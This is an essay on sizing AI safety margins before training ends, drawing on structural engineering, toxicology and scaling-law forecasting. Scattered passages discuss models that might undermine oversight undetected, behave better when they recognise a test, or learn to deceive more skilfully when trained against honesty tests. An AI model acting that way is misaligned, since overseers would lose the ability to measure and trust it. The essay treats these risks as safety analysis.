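# Setting safety margins when a model's capability is unknown before training finishes

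## Why the margin has to be set before the capability is known

Some protections around an AI model work only while the model's ability stays below a certain level, called the safeguard limit. A safety margin is the gap that a developer deliberately leaves between that limit and the ability it expects its next model to reach. Engineers leave similar margins in bridges and lifts, but they can weigh a lorry before they build the bridge. A model developer has to choose the margin before training starts, or at the latest during it, when only a forecast of the finished model's ability is available.

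### How developers build a model, and when they can test it

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, puts the cost of building a leading one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers build these models in stages. During pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising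 bad ones (reinforcement learning). They typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. They also connect the model to tools and to software (scaffolding) that lets it plan and carry out long tasks.

A model's abilities keep changing after pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and pretraining runs. Testing at the end of pretraining would give a developer more time to react than testing later, but it misses a growing share of what the finished model can do.

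Testing is also slow. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which requires stronger protections for stronger models, explains why. A serious test will probably involve fine-tuning the model for the tasks in question, which takes time, and testing in the middle of a training run takes extra effort. An unfinished model can also look weaker than it will soon be, because it has not yet had some of its fine-tuning and its performance may not rise in step with computation partway through the run.

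Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, using methods such as careful prompting, access to tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning. Without it, a test can badly underestimate the model. For example, a model with safety training may refuse every question about dangerous chemistry and score as though it knew none. Even with good elicitation, a test result shows only that the model can do at least that much. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that no method could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

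Better tests have not removed the difficulty. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model), Anthropic said it had found oversights late in its evaluations that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. The model also achieved the maximum score, or close to it, on many of the company's most concrete tests, so those tests could no longer measure the extent of its abilities. The company therefore relied more on performance trends, which it called noisy, and on staff impressions, which it called "inherently subjective".

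### Safeguards that work only up to a point

Developers organise their response to rising ability around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they judge that a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys how the Forum's members, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI, use them. Names differ (Google's term is "Critical Capability Levels"), but the logic is "if-then". If a model has a certain ability, then certain protections must be in place before the developer deploys it or trains it further. One of Meta's examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology, in a scenario where that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The Forum argues that this arrangement spares developers from building expensive safeguards too early while still making sure they build them in time. Building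 them in time depends on someone noticing early enough that the model has reached the threshold.

A developer can be wrong about the threshold, which describes the model, or the safeguard limit, which describes the protection. Security is one such protection. Anthropic promised in 2023 that for models at its AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, it would make theft of the weights unlikely to succeed for non-state attackers and significantly expensive for states. Its definition of non-state attackers included hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies, but excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. Security designed for a certain class of attacker can stop being enough as the model improves. A more capable model is worth more to steal and does more damage once stolen, and at some level of capability a state will find the theft worth the expense.

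Other safety arguments rest on the model being unable to do something. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might cause serious harm by acting on its own against its developer's wishes. The report's case for safety relied partly on strong evidence that the model could not work very reliably for a long time without being detected, as some routes to harm would require. An argument like this takes no effort to maintain, but it stops holding as models improve. Anthropic wrote down the conditions under which the analysis would also cover a later model with similar capabilities and risks. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from the same year, did not.

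Anthropic's safety argument still depends partly on its models lacking certain capabilities. The first claim in the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without being caught. The limitations listed there include that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and that they might change suddenly with scale. Either possibility would be a reason to stop relying on the argument some way before it is expected to fail.

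### Why the last test comes too late

One reason to set the margin early is that safeguards take a long time to build. Waiting for test results on the finished model before deciding what protection it needs may not leave enough time to build that protection before release. In September 2023 Anthropic described its ASL-3 measures as in preparation and expected them to require substantial effort and investment. It released the first model under them, Claude Opus 4, twenty months later, in May 2025. That interval overstates the building time, since the company may have had parts of the system ready before any model needed them. But even a quarter of it is five months, and developers now often have much less than that between finishing a model and launching it.

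METR, an independent organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) against another of the plan's assumptions, that a model is harmless until the public can use it. A model's weights are computer files, and a thief who copies them gets the model without the developer's filters. METR points out that training is much harder to reverse than release. A company can end the risk from public users by withdrawing the model, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if training stops. For the same reason, Anthropic in 2023 applied its ASL-3 standard to any model that is dangerous at any stage of training, including after pretraining but before the model has learned to refuse harmful requests. Security against theft therefore has to be ready before the weights become dangerous, which may be weeks before anyone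 can run a full test.

Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, usually for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. The time for checking has since shrunk. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks, though OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. Internal models, and the staff who use them, often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, so a weak safeguard matters at least as much in internal use as in public use.

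Mythos Preview shows how little time a developer can have to learn what a model can do before staff start using it. Early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities, and for the first time Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour before opening it to widespread internal use. The review lasted 24 hours. Staff had the model from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it publicly six weeks later, on 7 April. By then, testing had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic's protections during those six weeks had to be adequate for a model whose abilities it was still discovering.

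Overshoot is how far a model has passed a threshold by the time anyone measures it. A possible case arose later in 2026. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were heavily using an unreleased model, called Model 2, to write software and generate training data. The company said AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, the level at which it expected trouble might begin, but it was less confident of this than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date. This is not established, but the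 outside assessment came out sixteen weeks after the date it concerned, and the models had been in use in the meantime.

In 2025, METR advised companies to forecast what their future models will be able to do and not to develop models their protections cannot handle. To follow that advice, a company has to compare its forecast with the limit of what its safeguards can handle, and decide how far below that limit the forecast must be.

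### A run at ten times the last model

The comparison requires a common scale. Effective compute provides one by adjusting the amount of training computation for improvements in method, which let the same amount of computation produce a better model each year. Anthropic defined it in 2023 as roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without any improvements in method. If a developer doubles its computation and better methods make each operation five times as effective, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 5 = 10. In practice, developers infer effective compute from results, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen. They do this using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's size, data or computation to its performance.

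Suppose a developer plans a run at 10 times the effective compute of its last model and has a safeguard it trusts up to 30 times. The 30 is shorthand for a judgment that the safeguard can cope with the abilities the developer would expect from a model at that scale. The margin is the gap between 10 and 30. Expressed as a ratio, called the safety factor, the margin is 3.

A factor of 3 sounds comfortable, but a few ordinary errors can use it up:

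- Training goes better than forecast, and the model performs like one at 15 times. The factor falls to 2.
- Over the following year, users find better prompts and tools, and the same model performs as though it had twice the effective compute. It is now at 30 times, and the margin is gone.
- The safeguard was never good up to 30 times. It really gives out at 20.

The model has now reached 30, but the safeguard protects only up to 20. The ratio of protection to capability is about 0.67, and any ratio below 1 means the model's capability exceeds what the safeguard covers. The errors were factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.5. None is outlandish, but they multiply to 4.5, and the developer had allowed for 3.

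### What the developer does not know

Each error in the example comes from a different unknown, and better knowledge of one does little to settle the others.

A developer that sets its safety margin before training ends has to forecast how capable the model will be. Extrapolating from earlier models can underestimate this. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's gains over earlier models were above the previous trend, so a developer that had set its margin by that trend alone would have started with a smaller margin than it thought.

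People can also make a model more capable after it has been tested, even long after its developer has finished with it. Anthropic tried to allow for this in its 2023 policy by classing a model as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous capability either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of the original training. This rule covers an attacker with a modest budget, but only one who uses the best techniques known at the time of the test. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the size of future improvements was hard to estimate, and a thief can keep stolen weights until those improvements arrive.

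The easiest unknown to neglect is where the safeguard fails, because developers built the safeguard and may feel they already know. Tests of a filter show how it performs when it is switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against bioweapons requests were off during 133 million chats with contractors. No estimate based on the filters' test scores would have predicted that gap in coverage.

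A developer could use a very large margin to allow for this uncertainty, but larger margins have drawbacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, because of the model's capabilities. The company planned to keep the wider margin while it worked on its filters' false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that they block by mistake. A margin on training itself means a smaller model, or a delay until stronger safeguards are ready.

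## Set the safeguard's limit and choose a safety factor

Structural engineers also pay for their margins, in extra steel and concrete, and over about 150 years they have developed methods for deciding how much margin is enough. These methods compare a structure's strength, R, which is the greatest load it can bear, with the load, S, that it will actually have to bear. The structure fails if S exceeds R. For an AI model, R is the safeguard limit and S is the capability that the model turns out to have.

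Engineers know neither quantity exactly. Batches of steel vary in strength, and nobody knows how heavy the worst snowfall of the next fifty years will be. In a guideline for foundations and other structures in the ground, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) counts any unintended behaviour as failure, such as a wall that bends too far, even if nothing collapses. A safeguard likewise fails when it stops doing what the developer relied on it to do, even if nobody is harmed.

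There are three common ways to size the gap between R and S: one fixed ratio, a separate factor for each source of error, and a calculated probability of failure.

### A fixed safety factor

The simplest rule requires R divided by S to be at least some set number. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which can carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Builders have always added spare strength, but explicit safety factors seem to date only from the nineteenth century. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

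Aircraft have a smaller factor. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires designers of large aircraft to multiply the limit load, roughly the greatest load they expect in service, by 1.5. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the number back to the US Air Corps, which adopted it in 1930. The factor had nominally been 2 in the early 1920s. Engineers kept 1.5 because they saw that aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, not because they had derived it from a theory. A larger factor would make aircraft heavier, but reducing it to 1.4 would cut the weight of the structure by only about 4%, which is less than people expect. Even 1.5 is not always enough. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence far beyond its design limit.

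The figure of 1.5 is therefore based on decades of flying, and a developer cannot simply use it for a model. In the earlier example of a training run, the forecasting error alone would have used up an aircraft's entire safety factor.

People at NASA have copied safety factors without the conditions attached to them. The agency's usual factor for spacecraft, 1.4, came from a study for the booster of the X-20, a military spaceplane. The study paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent bending, but NASA's programmes later dropped the second factor. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, some Air Force payloads that had already passed full load tests needed modifications before they could fly. Engineers agreed that calculations with a factor of 2.0 would be enough for the modifications, and people later used that factor to justify not testing structures at all. Zipay and colleagues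 call this unacceptable, because a high factor cannot make up for a wrong understanding of how the structure carries its load. A developer with a wide margin may be similarly tempted to skip a difficult test of its safeguard.

A safety factor also means little until the engineer says what counts as the limit. In a history of steel design, Taras (2021) records that around 1930 engineers divided the stress at which steel breaks by 3. By about 1950 they divided the stress at which it permanently deforms by about 1.7. The factor fell by almost half, but the allowed stress barely changed. The older rule allowed about 140 megapascals, and the newer one allows 141 for steel that deforms at 240 megapascals. Similarly, if one developer set its safeguard limit where the first attacks get through and another set it where most of them do, the second would report a larger safety factor for the same protection.

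Toxicologists use much larger safety factors. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces these to 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to set the acceptable daily intake of a food additive by taking a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals and dividing it by 100. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, multiplied by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. For substances that may cause severe harm, the factor can reach 5,000.

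In some ways, an AI developer's problem is more like a toxicologist's than a bridge builder's. The developer also tests one population (earlier models, hired testers) and has to protect against another (the next model, real attackers). Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that engineers and toxicologists had ever discussed their methods with each other. In toxicology, the effect of a safety factor depends on how harm rises with dose. Dividing the dose by 100 divides the risk by 100 only if the two are proportional, and at very low doses nobody knows whether they are. A developer that halves a model's planned capability has no better reason to assume that it has halved the risk.

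### A factor for each source of error

A single number hides what it is for. Modern European building codes, the Eurocodes, split it into partial factors. The engineer divides a cautious estimate of strength by one factor, multiplies a cautious estimate of load by another, and checks that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load:

R / γ_R > γ_S × S

The size of each factor (γ, gamma) depends on how uncertain the quantity it applies to is. A beam's own weight is easier to predict than the load from a blizzard, so *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends a lower factor for self-weight where the material varies little, and slightly higher factors for wind and snow.

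For AI, this would give one factor for errors in the forecast, one for capability that users and developers get out of the model later, and one for errors in the safeguard limit. Writing the factors separately lets the developer see where better knowledge would reduce the margin most. Multiplying them can overstate the margin needed, because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once.

Partial factors can still be too crude, as American engineers found with snow. From about 1980 they multiplied the fifty-year snow load, which is reached on average once in fifty years, by 1.6, a factor based on the average behaviour of snow at eight places. Maguire, Bean and colleagues (2022), in *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22*, explain why the new national standard abandoned it. Minneapolis gets substantial snow every winter, so its worst winters are not very different from ordinary ones. Baltimore usually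 gets little, but a run of heavy storms in unusual cold could bring far more. The same factor therefore gave the two cities different levels of safety. Under the new method, Baltimore's design load rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot, while loads in places like Minneapolis could fall. For a developer whose forecasts are usually close but occasionally very wrong, the typical error is likewise a poor guide to the margin it needs.

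### The reliability index

The new snow loads come from asking directly how likely the load is to exceed the strength. If R and S are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the answer depends on one number, the reliability index β (beta):

β = (mean R − mean S) / √(variance of R + variance of S)

The numerator is the average gap, and the denominator is the gap's standard deviation, which measures how far it tends to stray from its average. β is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If the gap is normally distributed, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An index of 1 means a failure probability of about 16%, 2 means 2.3%, 3 means 0.13% and 4 means 0.003%. For other distributions, engineers calculate the probability first and convert it into an index. *Reliability*, part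 of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), defines β this way.

A beam with a mean strength of 60 and a mean load of 40 has a safety factor of 1.5. If the standard deviations of strength and load are 4 and 3, then β = 20 / √(16 + 9) = 4, and the beam has about one chance in 30,000 of failing. If both standard deviations double, the safety factor is still 1.5, but β falls to 2 and the chance of failure rises to one in 44.

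The index can also produce the partial factors. The Joint Research Centre gives a formula that moves each quantity from its mean towards failure, in proportion to its share of the uncertainty. For the second beam, with standard deviations of 8 and 6 and a β of 2, the formula lowers the strength from 60 to 47.2 and raises the load from 40 to 47.2. The partial factors are 60 / 47.2 = 1.27 and 47.2 / 40 = 1.18, and their product is the original 1.5. Strength gets the larger factor because it is the less certain of the two. (Real codes apply their factors to cautious estimates and not to means, so their published values are not directly comparable.)

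For AI, errors in effective compute multiply, so a developer would put the logarithms of R and S into the formula. R and S also may not be independent. An inexperienced team that tests both the model and the safeguard will probably underestimate what the model can do and overestimate what the safeguard can stop, and both errors shrink the gap. With a correlation of −0.5 between strength and load, the second beam's chance of failure rises from 2.3% to 5%. Using separate teams for the two tests would help a little.

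### How reliable is reliable enough?

The US standard sets a target reliability index of 3.0 for ordinary buildings that give way gradually. Maguire and colleagues translate this into 3 failures a year for every 100,000 buildings. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) gives the Eurocode targets as 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3 over fifty years, rising with the consequences of failure. The one-year targets for the same three classes are higher, at 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2, because a building has much less time to fail in one year than in fifty. An index therefore can't be interpreted without its period. For a model, the period might be a few months of internal use, but if someone steals the weights, the period has no obvious end.

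Code writers took their targets partly from economics and partly from older codes. Vrouwenvelder's simplified economic model adds the cost of extra strength to the expected cost of failure and finds the minimum total. If each added unit of strength cuts the probability of failure by the same proportion, the best probability is inversely proportional to the cost of failure, so a failure that costs ten times as much should be ten times less likely. Each tenfold increase in that cost requires only the same fixed amount of extra strength. This is reassuring for anyone who has to pay for margins, but it depends on added strength continuing to cut the probability of failure by the same proportion at the extremes.

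The other way to choose a safety factor is to calibrate it against older codes. AI developers cannot do this, because no earlier AI safety margins have proved adequate over decades of use.

JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes an annual reliability index of 4.2, or about one failure in 100,000, for the most common kind of structure. It recommends a higher index where a part could collapse without warning, and a lower one where the uncertainty is very large, as with earthquakes, because high reliability then costs too much. A developer could not rely on that lower target if the consequences of failure were extreme, because the table does not cover such cases. The committee considers consequences extreme if construction and failure together would cost more than ten times as much as construction alone, and the absolute loss is also large. It then recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which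 might show that the structure should not be built at all. For a model that cost $500 million, any failure that did more than $4.5 billion of damage would exceed that ratio, and an engineered epidemic could do many times more.

### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

The snow loads example shows how useful probabilities can be, but Hansson argues against relying on them alone. He starts from five things that safety factors traditionally guard against: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, a faulty theory of how the structure fails, an unknown kind of failure, and human error. An engineer can in principle describe loads and materials with probabilities. The other three are mistakes or gaps in the analysis, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correctly allow for its own errors.

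Extreme values are hard to estimate even for loads and material properties, because engineers often have too few measurements to tell which statistical distribution fits. Two distributions that give similar probabilities for ordinary values may give very different ones for the rare values that cause failures.

Hansson imagines a ship that a convincing analysis shows to be practically unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson argues that a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and going without lifeboats would then be disastrous.

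NASA's engineers disagree with part of this and say the factor of 1.5 does not cover errors in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or faulty manufacturing. They call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence" if the factor saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole. The structural engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argue that too much attention to partial factors hides the greatest danger to the public, gross error in design or construction. JCSS and the Joint Research Centre also leave human error out of their reliability calculations and assign it to quality control.

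I think the two sides are answering different questions, one about what a reserve does and one about what an engineer may count on.

Spare strength resists extra load whatever the cause, so Hansson is right that a fixed safety factor gives some protection against things nobody has modelled. But if a storm and a calculation error happen at the same time, the same reserve cannot cover both, so NASA's engineers are right not to count it towards both.

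Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both methods. Engineers can use probabilities to set priorities and judge how much a safety measure helps, but they need safety factors for dangers whose probability can't be meaningfully estimated. For a developer, this suggests calculating a margin for the errors it can estimate, then adding a reserve that isn't assigned to any of them. No theory determines how large the reserve should be.

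Reserves cannot prevent every kind of failure. The bioweapon filters were off during Anthropic's contractor chats, and a larger gap between R and S would not have turned them on. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles from the engineering literature in four groups, and reserves are one of those groups. The others are designs that avoid the hazard altogether, designs that fail safely, and procedures.

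### Stating a limit that someone can test

All three methods need a value for R. A testable limit specifies the safeguard, who attacks it and for how long, what counts as a failure, and how capable the model is. For example, a developer could claim that its filter holds up to a score of 60% on a certain biology test, meaning that on a model with that score, ten trained biologists with forty hours each cannot get a complete set of dangerous instructions past the filter. An outsider could check this by hiring ten biologists to try. "Our filter can handle models with advanced biology skills" does not provide a value for R, because no result could show it to be false.

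The stated limit should be a low estimate. Engineers often use the strength that only 5% of specimens fall below, and they lower that figure further when the sample is small. Safeguard tests also need to allow for small samples. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who can try a thousand times would expect to get through about ten times.

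*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends similar caution when judging the model's capability. If the uncertainty range around a test result overlaps the threshold, the developer should test more before concluding that the model is below it. The paper also favours setting thresholds well below the dangerous level, for example halfway to a human expert's ability, especially for models whose weights the developer intends to publish.

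A developer cannot calculate a safety factor by dividing test scores, because a model that scores 80% is not twice as capable as one that scores 40%. The developer has to translate the scores into effective compute or state its margin as a difference in points. The safeguard's limit is also hard to find. Engineers can load a steel bar until it breaks, but a developer cannot test its safeguard on a model stronger than any that exists. It can measure how the safeguard's performance declines across existing models, or give testers expert help to stand in for the ability those models lack. Either way, a limit of 30 times the last model's effective compute is an extrapolation and needs its own allowance for error.

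Measuring only capability may also be a mistake. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites an argument that a capability threshold alone is not a safe operating limit, and that the limit should also reflect the model's behaviour, society, governance and ethics. Behaviour is the easiest of these to use here, since a safeguard that holds for a cooperative model may fail for an equally capable one that works against it.

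### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable likelihood and severity of harm, which a capability threshold does not. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that a threshold could limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage.

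They argue that risk thresholds address what people actually care about. Fixing the acceptable risk in advance gives a company less room to persuade itself that whatever it has built is safe enough. The company can also compare spending on different dangers, and it can change its safety measures as better ones appear, provided the risk stays below the threshold.

The case for capability thresholds is mainly practical. Testers can measure what a model does far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance that a terrorist will succeed with it. A company under pressure might also produce an artificially low risk estimate to pass. And someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. Koessler and colleagues would ultimately leave that decision to regulators, whom they consider the most legitimate people to make it. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability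 thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They give training compute a smaller role, as an early filter for models that need a closer look.

Sizing a margin takes both kinds of threshold, because capability provides the scale on which R and S lie and acceptable risk determines how far apart they should be. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a certain disaster in a year, and estimates that if the model outgrew its safeguard, the disaster would follow with a probability of 1 in 100. The developer can then allow a 1 in 100 chance of the model outgrowing the safeguard, which requires a β of 2.3. If the second estimate should have been 1 in 10, the allowable chance falls to 1 in 1,000 and the required β rises to 3.1. The tenfold error in the risk estimate increases the required gap by only a third. Unreliable risk estimates are therefore somewhat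 less damaging than they sound, although this result assumes a normal distribution, and a distribution with more extreme cases would require a larger increase.

Companies have been slow to provide the first number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 16% on setting a risk tolerance. The framework described implicitly unacceptable scenarios, such as helping someone create a biological agent that could kill millions, but did not specify how likely such an outcome would have to be before the company stopped.

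### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

AI developers have few records of failure compared with engineers, though engineers also extrapolate a long way. The snow standard aims at one failure in 30,000 years, and most weather stations have been running for less than 50. But the engineers had measurements from nearly 8,000 sites, while a developer has only a short series of its own models, each built differently from the last. With so little data, any calculated failure probability below a few per cent mostly reflects the shape of the curve someone chose.

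Engineers also benefit from what the Joint Research Centre calls hidden safety. They make cautious simplifications, round dimensions up, and size a whole structure for its weakest part, so real structures fail less often than the calculations predict. Nobody has shown that AI safeguards have similar hidden safety, and poor elicitation has the opposite effect because it underestimates what a model can do.

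The load on a safeguard also differs from the load on a roof, because developers raise S on purpose, and a safeguard that has worked so far gives them a reason to train the next model. Snow varies from year to year, but a roof built for Baltimore's climate does not face ten times as much snow after each winter it survives. A safety factor therefore applies only to one model and one safeguard, and the developer has to work it out again for every new run.

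Attackers make this worse because they look for the weakest point. JCSS already asks for higher reliability in structures with several equally important ways of failing. If a safeguard has 100 independent weak points, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being open to attack, the chance that at least one is open is nearly 10%. An attacker can try all 100, whereas a storm would hit an open one only by luck, and the attacker can then tell other people which one worked.

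Models can also change in response to testing. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that goes unnoticed until the driver needs it. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them by giving it an apparent opportunity. Training the model to pass such tests may teach it honesty, or it may teach it to exploit the test and deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. A model that can recognise a test creates a similar problem for the margin. Unlike steel, it may behave better when inspected, so its measured S may be lower than the S that the safeguard meets in use.

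The engineer's wider complaint is that the AI industry does not handle risk as a mature industry would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, published the complaint. The engineer roughly estimates that the highest risk oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. If an operator cannot show that a potentially catastrophic operation is safe enough, the operation does not start. Frontier developers have benchmarks instead of the decades of failure data that a refinery has, and the engineer knew of no major laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after all its safety measures. The engineer compares the oil and gas figure with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%, but admits that the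 comparison is loose because the survey concerns a whole field and not one project in one year. The engineer concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

A defender of margins can answer that engineers also set safety factors before they had good statistics. Wöhler had no reliability index, and the Air Corps chose 1.5 because aircraft with roughly that factor had held up in flight. Koessler and colleagues likewise encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, while the estimates are still poor. To set even a rough margin, a developer has to write down what it thinks its safeguard can stop and what it expects the model to do, and either statement can later be publicly shown to be wrong. A developer without a margin is still relying on R exceeding S, but hasn't estimated how likely that is.

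This answer works for a developer that will train the model anyway, and for harms that a company and its neighbours could survive and learn from, as early aircraft builders did from crashes. For a harm that could happen only once, the JCSS advice about extreme consequences seems the better guide, and a safety factor of 3 or 30 is not enough to decide whether to start the run.

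## Forecast the model's capability before training starts

A developer usually forecasts the model's capability, S, in two steps. It first uses the amount of computation it plans to use to estimate the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It then uses the loss to estimate the model's downstream performance, which is how well the model will do on actual tasks. Loss is much easier to forecast than downstream performance, but a safeguard's limit depends on what the model can do.

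### From compute to loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. Developers average the loss over a large body of text.

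Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law for loss. With simpler letters, it is:

L(p, d) = e + a/p^i + b/d^k

Here p is the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) and d is the number of tokens in the training text. The three terms are:

- e, the loss that would remain if the model were infinitely large and had unlimited text to learn from. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so no model can predict every word.
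- a/p^i, the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- b/d^k, the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training text.

The values of a and b determine how large the extra losses are, and i and k determine how quickly they shrink. The developer trains a series of small models, finds the five values that best fit their losses, and then puts the planned model's p and d into the formula.

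Training takes about 6 × p × d arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, the loss above e falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −ik/(i + k). If i and k are both 0.3, the power is −0.15, and ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above e. Halving the loss above e takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times the compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the formula for this multiple.

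The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a similar formula, with compute in place of p and d, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code with high accuracy. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, but without using any results from the run.

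One successful forecast over a factor of 10,000 does not show that such forecasts usually work, and companies have less reason to publish the ones that fail. Even the field's two most influential studies of scaling contradicted each other. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than training text, so early language models were trained on too little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to methodological choices that matter most for small models.

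*Small-Scale Experiments* identifies tuning as the most important of these choices. Tuning means finding good settings for a training run, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. The researchers fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

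Even with good tuning, the researchers' law held over only about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, separate fits that had agreed near the data gave different predictions, because e is hard to estimate from the losses of small models. In one comparison of two model designs, the design that did worse at every size tested was predicted to overtake the other eventually if each had its own value of e, but not if they shared one.

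### From loss to test scores

A low loss means that the model gives high probabilities to the right words, but a test score can also depend on the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains this for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. To forecast the score, a developer therefore also has to know how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options.

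The researchers measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they scored only the log probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer with the other options, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

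Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one was competing with the right answer, so these shifts don't cancel out. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

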